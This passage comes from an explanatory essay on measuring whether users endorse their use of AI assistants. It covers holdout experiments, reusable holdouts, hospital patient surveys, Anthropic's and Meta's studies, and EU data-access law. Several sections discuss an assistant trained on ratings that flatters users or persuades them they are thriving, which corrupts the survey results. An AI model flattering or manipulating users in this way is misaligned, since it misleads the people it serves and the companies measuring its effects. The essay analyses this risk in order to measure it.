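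For an assistant, I would expect the same disagreement, so a company should publish both kinds of answer.

### How many people a holdout needs

Suppose the invented company withholds a feature from some users and wants to detect a 5-point difference in endorsement, when about half of users endorse their use. The number of answers it needs is:

answers per group = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (2.8 / difference)²

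Here p is the endorsement rate, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the experiment to detect it 80% of the time. With p at 0.5 and a difference of 0.05, the formula gives 1,568, or about 1,600 answers per group. If 20% of people respond, the company has to invite about 8,000 people per group.

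Detecting a small effect takes many more survey answers. If only a fifth of users use the feature, a 5-point effect on them is a 1-point effect on everyone, and the company needs about 39,000 answers per group. It can avoid most of this increase if it can tell, in both groups, who would have used the feature.

The groups don't have to be the same size. If the company collects 16,000 answers from ordinary users, it needs only a little over 800 from the holdout group, which takes about 4,000 invitations. That halves the size of the holdout group compared with using equal groups.

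None of this protects against non-response bias. Suppose the feature has no effect on endorsement but makes discontented users a fifth less likely to answer the survey. The group with the feature would then report 56% endorsement instead of 50%, a bigger difference than the company set out to detect.

### A survey that nobody trains on

The idea of held-out surveys comes from machine learning. A model can do well on the examples it learned from by picking up their quirks, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore split their data at random, train the model on one part, and test it on the other. The test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new examples, as long as nothing about the model depended on the test set.

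An endorsement survey can serve the same purpose. A company might train its assistant on thumbs-up clicks and use a separate survey, kept out of training, to check whether endorsement has risen too. If the trained score rises by 8 points and the held-out score by 1, most of the gain in the trained score probably doesn't reflect greater endorsement.

The protection weakens as managers use the survey to make decisions. Suppose the company never trains on the held-out survey, but its managers see the result every month and reverse any change that lowered it. After two years, the survey has shaped 24 decisions and become a slow training signal.

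If the same people answer the survey every month, the company will keep some changes that happened to please those particular people. Surveying new people each time removes that problem, but the company can still adapt to the question and to the moment when it appears, because those stay the same.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how misleading a reused test set can be. In its simulation, 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records each had 10,000 random traits and a random label, so no method could predict the label more than 50% of the time. An imaginary analyst kept the traits that seemed linked to the label in both sets and combined the best 500 into one predictor. The predictor was over 63% accurate on the test set but no better than chance on fresh data.

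### The reusable holdout

The same paper offers a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Suppose the invented company has endorsement answers from 20,000 users, along with their conversations, and wants software that predicts from a conversation whether the user would endorse their use. It puts half the records in a training set and half in a holdout set. Its analysts can do whatever they like with the training set, but can only ask Thresholdout how accurate a predictor is. For each request, the algorithm does the following:

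1. It checks whether any of its "overfitting budget" is left. If not, it stops answering.
2. It calculates the predictor's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy, which the analysts could have calculated themselves.
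5. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout accuracy with a little noise added, and reduces the budget by one.

If a predictor scores 71% in training and 70% on the holdout set, the analysts normally see 71% and learn only that the two scores roughly agree. If another predictor scores 78% in training and 66% on the holdout set, they see something like 66.3% and use up part of their budget.

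The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. One person's record hardly affects the replies, so analysts learn too little about the people in the holdout set to fit a predictor to their quirks.

Dwork and colleagues prove that a large enough holdout set makes it highly probable that every answer given before the budget runs out is close to the true population value. This holds however the analysts choose their questions, even if each question depends on earlier replies. The number of questions can be very large, provided that few of them involve overfitting.

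The held-out set can need to be very large, though. The formulas in the proof require about 70 million held-out records to guarantee, with 95% probability, answers within 5 points for 1,000 questions and a budget of 10. The proof covers the worst case, and its settings aren't meant for direct use. In the simulation, looser settings prevented overfitting with only 10,000 records.

The guarantee also applies only to the population that the records randomly sample, so if contented users answered more often, the figure the algorithm protects will be biased. The algorithm works on answers the company already has. Measuring endorsement of a new version of the assistant requires new answers, because nobody in the old data has used that version.

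A company could apply the same principle to launch decisions without using the algorithm itself. It could survey new people each time, tell the product team only whether endorsement fell by more than a set amount, and limit how often the team can ask. It could also keep another survey that nobody on the team sees until the end of the year.

### When flattery raises both scores

Suppose one update fixes factual mistakes and another makes the assistant more flattering. Each raises thumbs-up ratings by 4 points and endorsement in the held-out survey by 2. The company can't tell from these results which update helped people, even though nobody trained on the survey or peeked at it and the respondents really did say yes.

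The held-out score rose with the trained one because people who like their conversations tend to say the assistant is good for them. Training on ratings can break that link, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. In an extreme version, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a change improves a short-term measure but harms the long-term outcome the measure was supposed to predict. Facebook's feed with fewer quality rules is an example.

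A held-out survey is therefore more useful the less it resembles the training signal, which is another reason to survey former users and to ask about regret. A holdout group can also reveal harms that no rating of the assistant measures.

### When influence outlasts the assistant

As an earlier section explained, asking people after a month away doesn't reveal influence that lasts longer than the month.

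A holdout group that never had the assistant has no influence from it to wear off. Its members can't judge the assistant, but the company can compare their lives with those of users. If the assistant has persuaded users that they are thriving, though, their answers about their own lives may be wrong too. Records that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as exam results or days off sick, are safer.

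Google's method of giving both groups the same ads could be adapted to measure an assistant's lasting influence directly. An AI company would give one random group of users a new version of its assistant for three months while another random group kept the old version. Both groups would then use the old version for one session and say whether that session was good for them. If 60% of the first group and 54% of the second said it was, the earlier three months would account for the 6-point difference. The difference might reflect persuasion, or people might have learned to write better requests, so the company would have to find out what had changed.

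### When friends and colleagues use it

A holdout comparison assumes that giving the assistant to one person doesn't affect others, which is doubtful for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If people ask an assistant for recipes instead of calling their mothers, their mothers get fewer calls, whether or not the mothers use the assistant.

Suppose this lowers the share of people who say their life is going well by 4 percentage points among users and 3 points in the holdout group. The comparison would show a loss of 1 point, though both groups are worse off. The comparison can also exaggerate the assistant's effect. A worker without the assistant may look unproductive mainly because colleagues who have it now set the pace. Allcott and colleagues warn that their results apply to one person leaving Facebook, and that the effects would probably differ if a large share of users left at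 once.

One answer is to randomise whole offices, schools or towns, so that most of the people someone deals with are in the same group. This takes more participants, because people in the same office tend to give similar answers. With 50 respondents per office and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' answers, the company would need about 5,500 answers per group instead of 1,600.

People in the holdout group can also switch to a rival assistant. The comparison then measures the difference between the two assistants' effects, which may be close to zero even if assistants in general do a lot of good or harm.

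### Keeping a useful tool from people

The members of a holdout group bear most of its cost. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated what Americans would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, but the median was $11.40. At the average, keeping 4,000 people away from chatbots for six months would cost them a total of about $3 million. Most of that loss would fall on the few people who value chatbots very highly, perhaps because they rely on them for work or because of a disability.

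These prices may overstate the loss, since people who spent a month without Facebook then wanted less money to stay away. Members of the holdout group could also use a rival assistant, but the easier it is for them to find a substitute, the less the company learns.

Random selection is a fair way to share out a burden if there is a good reason to impose one, such as real uncertainty about whether the product helps people. Habit is not a good reason to run a holdout. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only when there is a clear question to answer, for instance because users take time to discover a feature.

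Withholding a protection is harder to justify than withholding a convenience. The people in Facebook's experiment had weaker protection from clickbait for two years. If an AI company has good evidence that an update stops its assistant from encouraging delusions, it shouldn't keep a random group on the old version to compare outcomes.

The company could release an ordinary feature to users in random order, so that everyone gets it within a few months and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. That limits how long anyone goes without the feature, but the experiment can only detect effects that appear within those months. For a longer holdout, the company could ask for consent, pay participants, and let anyone with a pressing need opt out before the random draw. The experiment would then not measure effects on the people who opted out, but the two groups would still be comparable.

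## Independent surveys and what independence requires

A company can run a flawless holdout experiment and then put the result in a drawer. The usual answer is an independent survey, meaning one whose sample, questions and publication the company being judged doesn't control. But several organisations often share the work of a survey, so it can be independent at one step and not at the next. Each of these decisions gives someone a chance to shift an endorsement figure:

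| Decision | What the person who makes it could do |
|---|---|
| Whose names go on the list, and who gets drawn from it | Leave out people who cancelled or complained |
| What the questions are | Ask whether the assistant saves time instead of whether using it is good for people |
| Who asks, and when | Have the assistant ask, or wait for a success |
| Who holds the answers | Try several ways of counting the people who said "neither", or train on the answers |
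| What to publish | Release the good year and shelve the bad one |

Suppose the invented company hires a polling firm and lets it write the question, wait a week before asking, and publish whatever it finds. But the company gives the firm a list of only its 500 current users. If the same 85 people answer, the firm will publish 82%. Hiring the firm removes the 6 points that came from asking after a pleasant exchange but leaves the other 32 points.

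With a list of all 1,000 sign-ups, the firm would get closer to the true figure of 50%. If 20% of all endorsers and 10% of everyone else answered, it would get 100 yeses and 50 noes, or 67%. So control of the list matters more here than whose name is on the questionnaire, though both surveys could be called independent in a press release.

### How American hospitals survey their patients

The most developed model comes from medicine. Since 2006, US hospitals have surveyed their patients under rules set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the government agency that runs public health insurance for older people. The survey, called HCAHPS, covers topics such as how well the nurses listened and whether the room was quiet at night. CMS publishes each hospital's results.

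CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2015) calls for surveying a random sample of adults who stayed in hospital at least one night for medical, surgical or maternity care. They are surveyed between 48 hours and 42 days after they leave, and everyone gets the same standard questions. Under the 2018 edition, a hospital can run the survey itself or hire an approved vendor, but it must not influence patients about the survey. This rule covers what staff say to patients and any other surveys the hospital runs at the same time. The 2025 edition makes any vendor responsible for identifying eligible patients, drawing the sample, asking the questions and sending the data to the government. The vendor must also accept site visits.

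CMS therefore controls the questions and publication, while the vendor selects the patients and surveys them. The hospital still picks and pays the vendor and supplies the list of discharged patients. The vendor can't sample patients missing from that list, and PRC, one of the vendors, tells hospitals that it is important to send complete, unaltered records.

CMS also adjusts the scores for patient mix, because some kinds of patient give higher ratings in any hospital. Older patients, for example, tend to give higher ratings, and more educated patients lower ones. A comparison of AI assistants would need a similar adjustment. Suppose 40% of lonely users and 60% of other users endorse whichever assistant they have. An assistant whose users are 70% lonely would score 46%, and one whose users are 30% lonely would score 54%. Recalculating both scores for a population that is half lonely gives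 50% each, which is fair if the first assistant simply attracts lonelier people.

Adjusting a comparison of assistants for users' loneliness is unfair if one of the assistants made its users lonely. If only 30% of its users were lonely when they signed up and more are lonely now, adjusting for their current loneliness hides the harm that the comparison should reveal. A pollster should therefore adjust only for what users were like before they started using the assistant. HCAHPS, a survey of hospital patients, is not entirely free of this problem, because it adjusts for how healthy patients say they are after they leave, which may partly be the hospital's doing.

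### What still goes wrong in the hospital survey

The scores depend on how the vendor reaches people. In a randomised experiment with about 27,000 patients from 45 hospitals, Marc Elliott and colleagues reported in 2009 that patients surveyed by telephone rated their hospitals more favourably than patients surveyed by post. Some differences equalled more than 30 percentile points in the hospital rankings. CMS now corrects for the survey method, but an AI company comparing its own pop-up survey with a rival's telephone poll would have no such correction.

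Only about a quarter of sampled patients answer the survey. Its rules also exclude patients discharged to nursing homes and those who die in hospital, which introduces survivorship bias. In 2015 the survey covered about 80–85% of inpatients.

Medicare ties part of what it pays hospitals to their patient survey scores, and the survey used to ask how well staff had controlled patients' pain. Doctors complained that this pressured them to prescribe opioids. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said it knew of no study showing that the questions had this effect, but it removed them from the payment formula starting in 2018 and later from the survey. Whether or not the doctors were right, an independent survey vendor could not have prevented the problem they described. A patient who got too many pills could sincerely report that their pain was well controlled, just as a user can sincerely praise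 an assistant that flatters them.

### What would transfer to AI assistants

An outside body could write a single endorsement question to use for every large assistant, approve the survey firms that ask it, set the survey dates and publish all the results on the same day. No company could then choose its own wording or skip a bad year.

The ban on influencing respondents is harder to apply to an AI assistant than to a hospital. A hospital can tell its nurses not to mention the survey, and patients fill it in after they've left. An assistant may talk to its users on the day the survey arrives, and some of them will probably paste the questions into the chat and ask for help answering them. So the rule would have to cover the assistant's replies, as well as any in-app messages about how much users have achieved.

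A hospital stay also has an end, and the hospital knows who its patients were. People use an assistant on and off for years, sometimes with two accounts or none. Surveying people six months after they sign up would standardize the timing, but it would still miss those who never made an account and count anyone with two accounts twice.

Hospitals take part in the standard patient survey because Medicare pays them less if they don't. Nobody has comparable leverage over AI companies. A large customer, such as a government buying assistants for its staff, could require a standard survey in its contract, but the survey would cover only its own employees.

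### Anthropic's survey of the public

Anthropic (2026) sampled the general public rather than its own users for its Public Record, the survey of 51,993 Americans mentioned earlier. YouGov surveyed members of its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. The sample was then weighted to match the US population aged 16 and over. Anthropic released what it called a snapshot of the results in June 2026.

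The respondents and the fieldwork came from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic commissioned the survey and decided what to release. It released some unwelcome results, including that only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 43% for independent experts. Publishing such results is some evidence against selective publication, although readers can't tell what a fuller release would have contained.

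The survey included both people who use AI and people who don't. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Worry about becoming mentally dependent on AI showed the same 16-point gap, at 46% and 62%. A survey limited to active users would have understated the public's worry about both.

Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't establish whether using AI calms people down. Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work alongside AI, or show them its limits. But people who fear the technology may avoid it, and people with secure jobs may be freer to experiment.

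Concern about jobs came up in 22% of the company's interviews with its own users, compared with 64% of answers in the Public Record. This 42-point difference is not necessarily due to selection, even though the company interviewed its own customers, who may be more contented than the general public.

Most of the 42-point gap between the interviews and the Public Record probably has a cause other than selection. In the interviews, people had to think of a concern themselves, while the Public Record showed them a list of 20 possible harms and had them flag the ones that concerned them. It then asked how worried they were on a five-point scale and counted everyone from "somewhat worried" upwards. Under that method, the figure for daily users at work was 54%. If Claude's users resemble them, selection accounts for about 10 of the 42 points, and the question format and other differences account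 for the remaining 32. This is only a rough estimate, because the interviews were worldwide and the survey was American. To measure the effect of format, Anthropic could give half of the next YouGov sample the open question and the other half the list.

The Public Record does not measure endorsement, because what people fear about AI can differ from what happens to them. Roughly a fifth of those worried about dependence said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with roughly a third of those who weren't worried.

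### Project Mercury and control over publication

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study, code-named Project Mercury, of what happens when people stop using Facebook. The public knows about it through a court filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta and other social media companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes internal documents cited in the filing, which report that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others.

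The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One unnamed researcher allegedly wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another allegedly worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a longer reply quoted by LegalReader, Stone described it as a pilot to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Stone said the pilot failed to solve that problem, so Meta did not continue the study.

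This objection is reasonable, because people in a deactivation trial always know whether they've given something up. But it applies equally to the Facebook and ChatGPT deactivation trials described in earlier sections, and the academics who ran those published the results along with their weaknesses. If Meta had done the same, other researchers could have judged how serious the flaw was. Outsiders also can't know whether Meta would have been as strict about a pilot that found Facebook made people happier.

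Much of the account remains untested. When the filing became news, the underlying documents weren't public, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that the company settled the first of these cases, brought by a Kentucky school district, in May, less than four weeks before it was due to go to trial, so that case will produce no verdict on what happened to Mercury.

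Whatever the reason for stopping, Meta had hired an outside survey firm, Nielsen, but kept the power to end the study and say nothing. The best protection is a public commitment before anyone knows the result. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović et al., 2025) described a planned international field experiment, after pilots with 894 people in three countries. If the results never appear, other researchers will know to ask for them. An AI company could do the same by announcing each endorsement survey, with its question and publication date, before sending the first invitation.

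### Legal routes to a company's data

Courts can force companies to disclose some data, though slowly and not always to the public. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by American states over harm to young users, while admitting no wrongdoing. An independent auditor will get access to the company's staff, raw data and internal documents to check that it keeps to the terms (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, said that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to trust the states' reading of figures they can't see. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants someone independent to measure the harm that young people experience.

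The settlement also creates a research foundation. In a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta promises to share "consented user data" with the foundation for independent research into teenagers' wellbeing. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* supports the idea but questions how free the researchers will be. Relying on consent also creates a sampling problem. Only 21% of the Character.AI users discussed in an earlier section agreed to donate their chats, and they differed from the rest. The foundation will need to know at least how the teenagers who refuse compare with those who agree.

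The European Union has a more general route in Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, and the company can ask for changes to a request only on limited grounds, such as trade secrets or security. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or the measures against them, and those risks include serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 mention A/B test results among the data researchers might seek.

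A separate part of the article covers data that anyone can see on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing research that uses such data. That part of the article would be little use for studying assistants, because most conversations with them are private.

Article 40 applies to an assistant only if the Commission has designated it, or a service it is part of, as a very large platform or search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI counted about 120 million monthly users there for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. But designating the search feature might leave out many of the conversations that matter most for endorsement, such as a chat about a break-up, because they involve no web search. An assistant that never searches the web may not qualify as either a platform or a search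 engine.

Even full access would cover only the data a company already has. Researchers could use Article 40 to check how many people ignored a survey, or whether those people soon stopped using the product, but not to make the company ask its former users how they feel.

### What only the company can do

The case for measuring endorsement in-house is strong. A company can usually reach everyone who signed up, including those who left after a day, while outside researchers usually have to rely on volunteers. The company can also check whether unhappy users had long conversations at night or bookings that failed, and it can assign features at random.

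Awan and colleagues worked independently of the companies whose assistants they compared. But they found most of their respondents on technology forums, and 79.5% of those who gave their details used AI chat daily or almost daily. Of the people who finished the questionnaire, 81.4% were daily users, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly, though only 20 of the people who gave up had rated it. A long questionnaire about chatbots, posted on such forums, was likely to attract heavy users even though nobody designed it to favour them.

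The two approaches can be combined. The company would give an outside firm records of every account, including closed ones, with codes in place of names. The firm would draw the sample, and the company would forward the firm's invitation with a link to a questionnaire on the firm's website. The firm could match the answers to usage records for respondents who agreed, but it would keep the answers itself so that the company never learned who had said what.

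The firm still relies on the company for a complete list of accounts. It could check the list by opening, say, 100 ordinary accounts beforehand without telling the company. If the company had left out 5% of accounts at random, the chance of all 100 appearing on the list would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A company that wanted a better score wouldn't leave people out at random, so the firm should use some of the test accounts to complain, click thumbs-down and cancel.

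An independent survey does not remove the assistant's influence on users' answers, because users whom the assistant has wrongly persuaded will sincerely tell a polling firm the same thing they would tell the assistant.

### What a published figure should disclose

A company that publishes an endorsement rate should publish the following facts with it. The right-hand column shows what the invented company would have to write beside its 88%.

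| Fact | The invented company's entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All 1,000 people who signed up |
| People invited | The 500 who still use the assistant |
| People who answered | 85 |
| Question, answer options and count for each | "Is using the assistant good for you?" Yes: 75. No: 10 |
| When people saw the question | Just after a pleasant exchange |
| Who asked, and any reward | The company, through a pop-up, with no reward |
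| Other versions or surveys, and their results | One, with different timing: 82% |
| Any use of the answers to train, tune or select the assistant | None so far |
| Who controlled the list, questions, data and publication | The company |
| Range if everyone missing had said no, or yes | 7.5% to 99% |

Companies will object that churn is a commercial secret, and the second row reveals it. A company that won't disclose its churn can still publish a figure for its current users, as long as it labels the figure "current users" in the headline and makes no claim about everyone who signed up.
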